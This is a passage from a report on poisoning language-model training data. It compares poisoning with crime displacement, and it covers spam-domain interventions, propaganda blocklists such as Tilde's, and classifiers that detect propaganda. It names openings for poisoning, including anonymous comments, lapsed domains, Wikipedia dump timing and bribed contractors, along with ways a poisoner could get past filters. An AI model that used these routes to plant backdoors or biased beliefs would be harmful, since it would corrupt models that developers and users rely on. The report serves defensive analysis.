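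The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the television programme, but ranked lists fell from 50 percent of the promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 percent the following September, as sellers moved to other formats such as answers to shoppers' questions. China's internet regulator also began a campaign in which it named malicious GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. Tang and colleagues, though, measured only retrieval, not any effect through training.

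### Search engines' rules against spam

In March 2024, Google introduced two rules against some of these methods. One forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI systems write them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). The other forbids buying expired domains and reusing them mainly to push worthless pages up the rankings. Google has since extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026).

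Google also seems to be rewarding self-promotion less. Peec AI saw no sign of a correction in early 2026, but *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a large fall in citations of these lists by October. Brands that ranked themselves first were also missing from 83 percent of the AI answers that used their pages. Lily Ray, the search consultant behind these figures, suggests in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now separates the pages it cites from the companies it recommends, so a company's list may help the rivals it names.

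If she is right, this works much like nofollow. The page stays online and the search engine can still use it, but the author's recommendation of itself no longer counts. It also has the same weakness, because writing another list takes little effort and other chatbots may still count such recommendations.

These rules apply only to Google's search results. A page that Google demotes is still on the web, where Common Crawl or an AI company's own crawler can collect it. The rule on expired domains has the same limit.

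### Whether a seller would wait for the next model

A seller would gain some value from getting into training data because chatbots don't always search the web. In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong asked ChatGPT for a travel credit card with no annual fee. It recommended a Bank of America card. Hours later it recommended a Chase card, drawing on training data rather than a web search. A preference learned in training could influence answers given without a search for as long as the model was in use.

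Waiting for this is a poor investment for most sellers. The text may take a year or more to reach a finished model, and instruction tuning may then remove most of its effect, as it did with the planted praise in Graf and colleagues' largest model. A GEO vendor also needs results to show its clients, and can get them much more easily from retrieval.

Luo and Chen make a similar distinction, listing sabotage as the motive for poisoning training data and commercial promotion as the motive for polluting the web. This fits how sellers behave now, but it need not last. A car maker or drug company expects to be selling the same brand in several years' time, so it could wait for poisoned data to influence a future model. Poisoning training data would also become more attractive to sellers if search engines got better at ignoring promotional pages. It is unclear whether any vendor already sells influence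 over future models.

Sellers may affect training without trying, because a crawler can copy the articles they write for chatbots to retrieve. The amount that reaches a corpus would depend heavily on the developer. If a crawler had copied all 1,185 of the bicycle maker's articles, about 15 would remain at Olmo 3's average survival rate of one in eighty, and about 700 at the rate in Meituan's more permissive pipeline. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, those 700 articles would contain more text than the smallest dose of brand praise that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model. But nobody has counted such articles in a real corpus or trained a model on them.

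A developer would have trouble removing these articles one at a time, because each looks like an ordinary buying guide, and blocking a whole platform would discard a lot of honest writing. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms look at accounts instead. An account with no audience that praises a liver tablet, a private hospital and a bicycle in the same month is easier to recognise than any of its articles, provided the developer has recorded who posted each one.

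## Displacement and the .cn domain rules

Offenders who are blocked may give up, or they may shift to another place, time, target or method. Criminologists call this shift displacement, and it is probably the most common objection to situational crime prevention. Researchers have usually found little or no displacement for burglary, robbery and other offences in physical places, but online it can be almost complete. When China made .cn domain names expensive and hard to register in December 2009, spammers moved to Russia's .ru within weeks and sent as much spam as before.

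Poisoners could switch between many of their openings about as easily as those spammers did, so closing only one will probably not reduce poisoning much. The main exception is curation, because planted text has to pass it wherever the poisoner posted it.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, such as burglars moving to the next street or switching to car theft, so they supplied 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations. In 27 percent, offences also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure covered, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

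The balance between the two depends on the kind of shift. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives a breakdown totaling 572 observations.

| Kind of shift | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

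Diffusion was more common than displacement only for shifts of place. Displacement appeared in 28 percent of the other 300 observations and diffusion in 17 percent. These less encouraging figures are more relevant to poisoning, because physical distance hardly matters online, and a poisoner who gives up on comment sections and starts a website has changed target and method.

Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement with the reduction in crime. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the fall in the target area, so on average the measures still prevented crime.

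Offenders who are blocked in one place often don't move to another, because moving takes effort and they know only certain places and methods. When banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no sign that the robbers had turned to bank branches or other kinds of robbery. The Center lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and other opportunities close by.

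Diffusion has two likely causes. Offenders rarely know exactly where a measure ends, so they may avoid places it doesn't cover. They may also overestimate how much harder the offence has become and decide it is no longer worth the effort.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To compare displacement with the gain from a measure, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It uses counts of offences from three areas, before and after the measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets it out as follows:

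WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the count in the area that received the measure, D is the count in a buffer area around it, and C is the count in a comparison area that neither the measure nor any displacement should affect. The letters a and b stand for after and before. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a citywide fall in crime.

Suppose that a council puts locked gates on the alleys of a housing estate. Burglaries on the estate fall from 100 to 60, those in the surrounding streets rise from 50 to 60, and those in a comparison district stay at 100:

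WDQ = (60/100 − 50/100) ÷ (60/100 − 100/100) = 0.1 ÷ (−0.4) = −0.25

A quarter of the burglaries kept out by the gates moved to the surrounding streets, but the gates still prevented 30 overall. If the measure reduced crime in its own area, a quotient of −1 means displacement cancelled the whole reduction, and anything below −1 means the measure increased crime overall. A positive quotient means the surrounding streets benefited too.

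Figures from a run-down neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, show diffusion. After police and housing officials introduced better lighting, fencing, youth outreach and other measures, offences fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the buffer area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. These counts give a weighted displacement quotient of about 0.26, although the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives 0.411.

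The quotient becomes unreliable when there are few offences to count. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, point out that the numbers it divides by can then be close to zero, so that a chance change of one or two offences produces an enormous result. They propose adding and subtracting the changes instead, with a second comparison area for the buffer:

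WDD = (change in R − change in its comparison area) + (change in D − change in its comparison area)

This weighted displacement difference has a wide margin of error. If each of the four areas has about five offences both before and after the measure, the measure would have to prevent more than 12 for the result to stand out from chance. That is more than twice as many as the target area had at the start. Confirmed cases of poisoned training data are rarer still, so an evaluator who counted only those could not tell whether a measure had stopped poisoning or moved it.

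### Weaknesses and later reviews

Guerette and Bowers's percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence consistent with displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred, and a few included no data to support their findings. The Center recommends treating the figures only as a general guide.

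The evaluations may also have missed some displacement. Evaluators who look only at the surrounding streets will miss offenders who move to a district whose police share no data, or who switch to an offence that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review from the British security research centre CREST, found displacement more often than Guerette and Bowers did. It covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some, as did 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion. These rates are higher than Guerette and Bowers's partly because CREST counted whole studies. If a study looked for displacement in five ways and found it once, CREST counted that as one out of one, while the older review counted it as one out of five. CREST also included police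 patrols, which accounted for many of the cases in which crime moved to another place.

One of CREST's cases involved a change of offender. After the port of Rotterdam introduced situational measures, port employees began helping cocaine traffickers by bypassing security checks or supplying information and access cards.

A broader review, *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), examined 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. One of the 17, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014), looked at neighbourhoods and whole cities rather than single street corners, and found no significant displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits overall.

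Nearly all of this evidence depends on offenders having to travel. A burglar knows the streets around home and work but has to learn the layout and risks of anywhere else. Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton (2019) observe in *Displacing big data* that online offenders do not have to relocate physically. The low displacement rates for street crime are therefore weak grounds for expecting low rates among spammers or poisoners.

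### What researchers have tested online

Researchers have properly tested very few situational measures against online offences. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a summary by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, considered only studies that compared offending before and after a measure was introduced, and included a similar group that did not receive it. The only studies that qualified were experiments with warning banners.

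In a typical experiment, researchers set up a decoy computer for hackers to break into. It showed each intruder a randomly chosen message, such as a warning that the intrusion was illegal or a neutral notice that the site was loading. The warnings appeared to shorten the intrusions, but had mixed effects on the number of intrusions and the number of commands typed. In a separate experiment, a deterrent message halved visits to a website offering barely legal pornography.

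Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. Brewer, de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues (2019), in a chapter of *Cybercrime Prevention*, found that situational measures are by far the most common kind used against cybercrime, but that it is still unclear whether they can prevent it effectively. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and found that most of the research used only a few of the 25 techniques.

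Banners are also a poor guide to preventing poisoning. They work by removing excuses or making an offence seem riskier, and a committed poisoner posting through a program would never read one. The measures that matter more for training data, such as requiring accounts, filtering text and excluding domains, make the offence harder, and none had met NSCR's standard by 2021. The best evidence on them comes from researchers who happened to be collecting spam data when the rules changed.

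### The price of a .cn domain

Spammers use up domain names quickly because any name that appears in their messages soon ends up on blocklists. For much of 2007 and 2008, China's domain registry, CNNIC, let people register a .cn name for one yuan, or about $0.15, with little paperwork. The names became popular with spammers, so CNNIC began to require formal paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals and through foreign sellers. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

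Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, collected web addresses from three streams of spam between November 2009 and March 2010, before and after the change. They compared the addresses with a widely used blocklist and looked up the registration dates of a sample of 1,000 domains.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2009 | CNNIC announced the new rules |
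| 14 December 2009 | The rules took effect, and new .cn spam registrations almost disappeared within days |
| Mid-December 2009 | Spammers registered a burst of .ru domains, which they had rarely used before |
| Mid-January 2010 | New .ru registrations reached the level that .cn had held |
| Late January 2010 | Within about a week, .ru names replaced .cn names in the spam itself |

The six-week delay before the spam changed suggests that the spammers had a stock of cheap .cn names, which still worked under the new rules. They could use these up while buying replacements elsewhere, so the new rules never interrupted their business.

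Total spam volume did not fall. New registrations under .com, .net and .org stayed fairly steady and can serve as the comparison group. Registrations under .cn fell from their usual level to almost nothing, while those under .ru rose from almost nothing to the level .cn had before, so the displacement quotient is close to −1. Spammers' costs rose slightly at most. CNNIC could still count the rules as a success, because its own domain was much cleaner.

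Much of the fall in .cn registrations came before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers had inside knowledge. The price and the paperwork changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. The researchers conclude that spammers are sensitive to price, partly because .ru was the next cheapest choice, but a demand for identity documents would also have driven many of them away.

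### Freezing pharmacy domains at eNom

A different approach is to leave registration open and shut down abusive domains afterwards. In September 2010 eNom, a company with over 8 percent of the world's domain registrations, agreed to let a pharmacy verification service called LegitScript identify customers running illegal online pharmacies. eNom then froze domains in waves, which took them offline and kept their owners from moving them to another company.

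Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com domains that led to online pharmacies and had been advertised in spam that September and October. Only 1,223 of them, or 9 percent, were registered through eNom. Their status in late January 2011 was as follows.

| Outcome | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen by eNom | 825 | 67% |
| Still active at eNom | 190 | 16% |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
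| No longer listed | 57 | 5% |

The spammers lost most of these domains for good, whereas CNNIC had let them keep using the ones they already owned. Of the 151 that escaped, 100 moved to the same competitor within three days in late October. All 100 belonged to one pharmacy programme, which was probably trying to move them before the next wave. Liu and colleagues think that spammers transferred only the domains in which they had invested, for example by getting them to rank well in search results. They could easily replace the rest.

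Even the 67 percent figure overstates the effect. Among the 13,063 pharmacy domains at other registrars, 47 percent also disappeared before their registrations expired, compared with 72 percent at eNom, counting frozen and unlisted domains together. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the agreement accounted for only about 25 percentage points of the eNom figure.

Most of the freezing also came too late. eNom froze the largest share of these domains on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the last spam that Liu and colleagues had used to identify them. An earlier study of one spam operation found that it used each domain for less than six days on average. The spammers had probably finished using many of the frozen domains already, so losing them would hardly have affected their profits.

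In any case, the agreement covered too little of the market to reduce the total. The 825 frozen domains made up about 6 percent of the pharmacy domains on the list, and spammers could register new names at hundreds of other companies.

### When a new address is a real loss

Losing a domain does more harm to a service whose customers have to find the new one. DDoS-for-hire services, which customers pay to flood a website or an opponent's internet connection with traffic, rely on repeat visitors. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when police in several countries seized 49 of these services' domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023.

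More than half of the sites from the first round came back, typically within a day, and all of those from the second came back within about two days. But the new domains attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, even though the names were very similar. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, while the second had little effect. No reduction lasted more than about six weeks, perhaps because the first round left about half of the services running and customers could switch to those.

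The police had also prepared for displacement by setting up fake services. Users who registered on these after the seizures got a warning instead of an attack. Discussions among users suggest that the whole campaign made them feel less safe, and some operators left the business. A defender who expects offenders to move can therefore also make their likely destination less attractive.

### Four conditions

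These cases suggest four conditions that make displacement likely: switching takes little money or effort, a close substitute exists, offenders have a stockpile, and some defenders do not take part. All four held for the spammers who left .cn. A new .ru name cost little and worked just as well in a message, their stock of old names lasted six weeks, and Russia's registry had not changed its rules.

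The cost of switching can be compared with what an offender expects to gain from the new opening. Moving pays if:

n × (r − c) > s

Here r is the average value of using the new opening once, c is the cost of each use, n is the number of uses before somebody closes that opening too, and s is the one-off cost of switching. For a spam domain, s is almost zero, so nearly any profit makes switching worthwhile. For a merchant account, s is much higher, which helps explain why blocking payments hurt spammers more than taking their domains did. Defenders can also reduce n by acting quickly, but a takedown after a domain's useful life has ended doesn't change n.

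Stockpiles mainly affect timing. They give offenders time to look for a substitute and can make a measure that eventually works appear to fail at first. An evaluator who looked only at spam messages in early January 2010 would have concluded that the .cn rules had no effect.

A measure that would work if adopted everywhere has only a local effect when adoption is partial. Liu and colleagues argue that a higher minimum price for domains worldwide would probably hold spammers back, though every honest buyer would pay it too, and that a higher price in one country would change little.

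### Openings for poisoning

The four conditions apply unevenly to the places where a poisoner might plant material.

| Opening closed | Likely substitute | What switching would take |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comments on WordPress sites | Other comment software, forums, or WordPress accounts | Adapting a posting program or registering accounts |
| Lapsed domains in an image dataset, through hash checks | A dataset without hashes | Buying different domains |
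| Predictable copying times for English Wikipedia | Subtle edits that nobody reverts, or another language's Wikipedia | Better writing or knowledge of another language |
| A website on a developer's blocklist | A new domain | A small fee and a wait for crawlers to find it |

Comment sections come closest to the .cn case. By Graf and colleagues' figures, if WordPress required accounts by default, an archive the size of Common Crawl's from April 2026 would still contain more than 3 million other pages that accept anonymous comments. A hypothetical $500 expense for adapting the posting program would add about 8 cents to each of the roughly 6,300 comments needed for 250 documents. That expense might deter a hobbyist, but not a campaign with a budget.

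Wikipedia's dumps are a better place to block poisoning, because Wikimedia runs them for every language and could protect them all at once. If it copied articles in random order only for English Wikipedia, poisoners could switch to other languages, many of which Carlini and colleagues found were already easier to poison. But a poisoner who wants to reach English speakers about one subject might not accept another language as a substitute, so displacement would probably be incomplete.

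A new website is cheap, but a poisoner who depends on crawlers loses the old domain's rating by moving and has to build it up again. Common Crawl copied far more of the Pravda network's English site after Common Crawl's software began to rate the domain more highly. This loss resembles the attack services' loss of visitors, except that fear of the police has no effect on crawlers.

Training data also has a stockpile, and it is a worse problem than the spammers' because using it doesn't exhaust it. Developers train on old crawls as well as new ones, and Olmo 3 drew on 104 releases of Common Crawl. If every website closed its comment section tomorrow, the comments already in those archives would remain available to developers. A measure at the posting stage therefore takes years to have its full effect, unless developers clean the old archives or stop using them.

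Partial participation can displace poisoning among site owners, but not among developers. If half of all websites block a planted comment, the poisoner can post it on the other half, just as a burglar put off by an alarm might try the house next door. A developer that filters out a planted page protects its own models without exposing its competitors to more poison, because the page is in the same crawl for all of them. Poisoners who wanted to reach that developer would have to get past its filters.

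### Getting past the filters

Curation is harder to avoid than any single website, since text from comments, wikis and new domains all has to go through it. A poisoner who can't get around a filter has to change the text. Hutchings and colleagues describe this displacement of method among fraudsters who face automated detection. For example, when merchants became better at spotting stolen credit cards, people who sold fraudulent airline tickets turned to hijacked loyalty accounts and passwords stolen from travel agents. Hutchings and colleagues say defenders must keep improving detection systems just to keep them as effective as before.

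Rewriting removed far more backdoors than brand praise in Graf and colleagues' tests, so some poisoners might respond to it by switching to belief manipulation, a different type of offence. CREST recommends judging displacement by comparing the harm it causes with the harm prevented. By that standard, having belief manipulation in place of backdoors may be a worthwhile exchange, because planted preferences often faded in later training, although any that remained would affect every user.

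A determined organisation could also stop posting on the web and recruit insiders, as the traffickers at Rotterdam did. Developers buy training data and hire contractors to write and label examples, and a bribed contractor could add poisoned examples without having to get them past a crawler. Bribery would take more money and carry more risk than posting comments, so only a few poisoners would be likely to try it. Developers who tighten their web filters still have reason to check their suppliers at the same time.

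Diffusion of benefits is also possible, because poisoners get so little feedback that they could easily overestimate how many companies use a new defence. Developers could encourage this by keeping their filters secret while announcing that they screen for planted text, though the secrecy would also hamper other developers and outside researchers.

Apparently nobody has measured displacement between these openings. Confirmed poisoning is too rare to count, but ordinary comment spam is plentiful and uses the same openings. If WordPress changed its defaults, researchers could count recognisable spam in crawls from before and after the change. WordPress pages would be the treated area, and pages using other comment software would be the buffer. Email spam could be the comparison, to show whether spammers had become more or less active overall. The count would have to last more than six weeks,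 in case spammers had stockpiled accounts.

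## Filtering out known propaganda sites

A developer who knows about a propaganda campaign can remove its text during curation without help from site owners. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Tilde blocked known propaganda sites and then removed whole topics from its Russian data, but did not measure whether this changed the model's answers. A later study of search results found that a list of sites missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives, largely because ordinary news outlets also publish those narratives.

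### What Tilde removed

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe two filters in *TildeOpen LLM*, one of which was a blocklist of domains that they applied to every language. To build it, they looked through the 300 most common domains in each language and combined public blocklists with their own. It covered known sources of disinformation, sites under EU sanctions (including the Pravda network), and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They do not report how many documents it removed.

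They call blocking the sanctioned sites a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU rules they cite prohibit broadcasting or distributing certain outlets' content, but it is unclear whether training a model on that content counts as distribution.

The other filter applied only to Russian text, because strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material remained after the blocking. The team sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They then discarded the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, fewer only than English, French, German and Polish among human languages.

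The team treats Russian differently because Russian law suppresses dissent on these subjects. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and other laws restrict what they can publish about LGBT rights. Russian pages on these subjects are therefore more likely to give only the state's view than pages in languages whose writers can disagree openly. The team also cites NewsGuard's chatbot audit, though the audit did not separate the effects of training from those of retrieval.

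The legal argument is strongest for pages written in Russia since 2022. As the team describes it, the filter did not check a document's date, country or opinion. It could have removed older history books, war reporting by exiled journalists and advice for gay teenagers, while keeping a propaganda article about the economy. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

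Tilde left other languages out of the topic filter because writers in those languages can express a range of views. But in an earlier post on Tilde's website, *The LLM data dilemma*, Bergmanis had called pro-Russian Serbian sites a bigger challenge than the banned Russian ones, because no EU ban covered them. One had published a story about NATO convoys flooding Polish roads, with fake photographs. Tilde's blocklist may have excluded such sites. If not, Tilde trained the model on their articles more than once, because it repeated its Serbian data about 2.2 times to balance the languages.

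### Whether the filters changed the model

Bergmanis and colleagues did not test TildeOpen for political bias because they had no suitable benchmark for most of its languages, and they warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. They also did not train a comparison model without the filters, because a single training run took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test that could help. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages, with web search turned off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 95.2, while models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which could have favoured Anthropic, although disinformation experts validated the grading. A high score doesn't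 show that a model's pretraining data was clean, because later training can also teach it to reject propaganda.

Comparing TildeOpen with other models on this test wouldn't isolate the effect of the filters either, because they differ in many other ways. An experiment that trains an existing model further on the documents Tilde removed would take less compute than a second full training run.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, followed by standard assistant training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

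This result gives developers a reason to care about state media in training data. But it probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a full corpus, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese and the extra training used only these articles.

### What a blocklist misses

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested how well a list of sites identifies propaganda. They chose 20 narratives common in Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. In January 2024 they searched for these in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Trained annotators read 2,183 of the resulting documents and judged that 388 (18 percent) supported the narrative searched for.

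The researchers then combined four public lists of propaganda sites into one blocklist. It caught only 35 percent of the supporting documents, and 57 percent of the documents it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting documents it missed, 69 percent were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz*, which argued that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead.

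The blocklist caught 69 percent of the supporting documents in Russian but only 4 percent in German. This gives some support to Tilde's approach, since the company was most worried about Russian. It also suggests that blocking sites would do little about the same narratives in German.

Tonneau and colleagues set a harder task for a blocklist than preventing poisoning requires. A German columnist who concludes, without any help from Moscow, that sanctions have backfired has not planted anything. A blocklist that kept out every Pravda page would therefore succeed completely against that network, even though it would miss the column.

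Text from known propagandists also spreads to sites that no list covers. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus that Tilde also used, for long passages shared with state-scripted or state-approved news. They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, 1.64 percent of the total. Only 12 percent came from known government or news domains, so a list of official sites would have missed most of them.

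Developers could catch many such copies by keeping the articles from blocked sites as a reference and searching the rest of the corpus for matching passages. This wouldn't catch translations or close paraphrases, but it also wouldn't remove the German columnist's writing.

### Judging each document

The alternative is to have a program read each document and decide whether it supports a narrative. Researchers usually score such programs with F1, which combines two measures:

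precision = documents correctly flagged ÷ all documents flagged

recall = documents correctly flagged ÷ all documents that should have been flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1. A program can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which lowers precision, or by flagging only the most obvious cases, which lowers recall. In Tonneau and colleagues' results table, XLM-R and SetFit are classifiers they trained on their own labels, and GPT-5.4 is a general language model they gave only instructions.

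| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| XLM-R | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| SetFit | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The trained classifiers might improve with more examples, since they had only 388 supporting documents. Newer language models may also do better than GPT-5.4. But the task is hard for people too, and the annotators' agreement was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The smaller language models often labelled documents that only discussed a narrative as endorsing it, which was also the annotators' most common mistake.

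These error rates would be a problem in a large corpus, where supporting documents are rarer than in a sample collected by searching for propaganda. Suppose a developer has a million documents about Russia, Ukraine and Western politics, and 2 percent of them support one of the narratives. In SWARM, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the documents that didn't support a narrative, and XLM-R about 19 percent. Those rates would produce the following results.

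| | GPT-5.4 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents removed | 14,000 | 12,800 |
| Supporting documents left in | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Other documents removed | 47,000 | 187,000 |

More than three quarters of the documents GPT-5.4 removed would be ones the developer wanted to keep. XLM-R would discard a fifth of the collection but miss over a third of the supporting documents. In a general corpus, the share of good text lost would be smaller, because a filter is unlikely to mistake unrelated text, such as a recipe, for propaganda.

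Having a large model read a whole corpus is also expensive. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 of 0.96, but it would have cost too much to run on all the data, so the company used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Both scores are far above those for propaganda, probably because technical information about weapons is easier to recognise than support for a political narrative.

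A developer could combine this approach with Tilde's. The topic clusters would identify, with little compute, the 5 percent of documents most likely to contain propaganda, and a stronger model would read only those. This would keep much of the exiles' journalism and the history in the training data, but propaganda outside the chosen clusters would still get through.

### Views and voices lost

Some of the 20 narratives in SWARM are crude falsehoods, such as the claim that Ukraine is not a state. Others are opinions held by many people who have no sympathy for Russia, such as the view that European foreign policy applies double standards. A filter for all 20 would also remove some ordinary political argument. The annotators had particular trouble with judgements of this sort, disagreeing on 25 percent of the documents about whether Russia's economy could prosper under sanctions but only 4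 percent of those about whether gay soldiers made Ukraine's army weak.

Using someone else's list of outlets doesn't avoid these judgements. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. In 2025, State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe from independent to state-controlled. A developer that blocked every state-controlled outlet in the database would lose Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and Al Jazeera along with RT.

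Filters can also affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven common filters on samples from Common Crawl. One list of offensive words removed 4.2 percent of the sentences naming Western women but 2.3 percent of those naming Western men, while two text-quality filters removed more of the sentences naming men. Tilde's topic filter probably had a larger effect on LGBT people, because it removed Russian-language text about them whether it was hostile or friendly.

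Blocking sites would remove proportionally more text from smaller languages. Li and colleagues counted the pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus that Tilde also used. The last column of the table, calculated by multiplying their figures, shows how much of each language's text would disappear if a developer blocked every state-controlled outlet.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of these from state-controlled outlets | Text lost by blocking them |
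|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Russian | 1.0% | Not given | At most 1.0% |

The real loss could be greater than these percentages, because much of the other web text in small languages is poor. Bergmanis found that machine-translated sites made up a quarter of the 300 most common domains in one Latvian dataset. In The Recursive's *AI Shouldn’t Be English-Centric*, Tilde called removing Russian propaganda from small languages' data a challenge, and said it had lost a large amount of text because of this and the need to balance subjects.

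But state media may also have the most influence on a model in these languages, because there is less other text to contradict it. A compromise would be to remove only the political coverage from state-controlled outlets and keep their sport, weather and recipes, which teach a model the language just as well.

Blocking propaganda also doesn't replace good reporting that has disappeared from crawls. In English web data, state-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent public broadcasters opting out of crawling. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on a model may be small. A developer that wanted the broadcasters' journalism back would probably still have to license it.

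### What larger developers disclose

Tilde has been unusually open about its filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones mostly described filtering for harmful content in general terms or not at all. They found no mention of it for OpenAI's GPT-4, xAI's Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3, and Google's Gemini report contained only a general statement about removing harmful content under company policies. These reports date from 2023 and 2024, so the companies may have disclosed more since.

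In its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods it used to clean the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model. The description doesn't mention poisoning, and the company's 2025 filtering experiment concerned weapons. Anthropic knows about the threat, since its researchers helped run the 250-document experiments.

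A developer may screen its training data for planted text without saying so. It could publish whether it does this, how much text it removes and whether the removal changes the model's answers, without giving poisoners a filter to test their text against.

Known propaganda is also easier to find than most poison, because the developer can start from a list of publishers and claims. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones and tried to find them without such clues. They used several programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most attempts found none of the poison, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject, with no harmful or garbled text that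 would reveal them.

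## Who could poison training data, and which controls make it harder

No one has firmly shown that an outsider's planted text changed a deployed model through training. But several groups have got text into web crawls, and others could attempt something more harmful with much less text. These groups differ in what they can do and in how soon they would know whether an attempt had worked.

| Actor | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Ability to see success | Strongest evidence |
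|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-aligned propagandists | Software that publishes millions of articles a year | Spreading a state's narratives, though perhaps not to AI models | Their own websites, which developers can block | Good for retrieval, poor for training | Articles in Common Crawl, but no proof that training was the aim |
| Protesters | Free tools and volunteers | Damaging AI, punishing crawlers or making a joke | Their own websites and public forums | Good for retrieval, poor for training | Open attempts, and one page in a released corpus |
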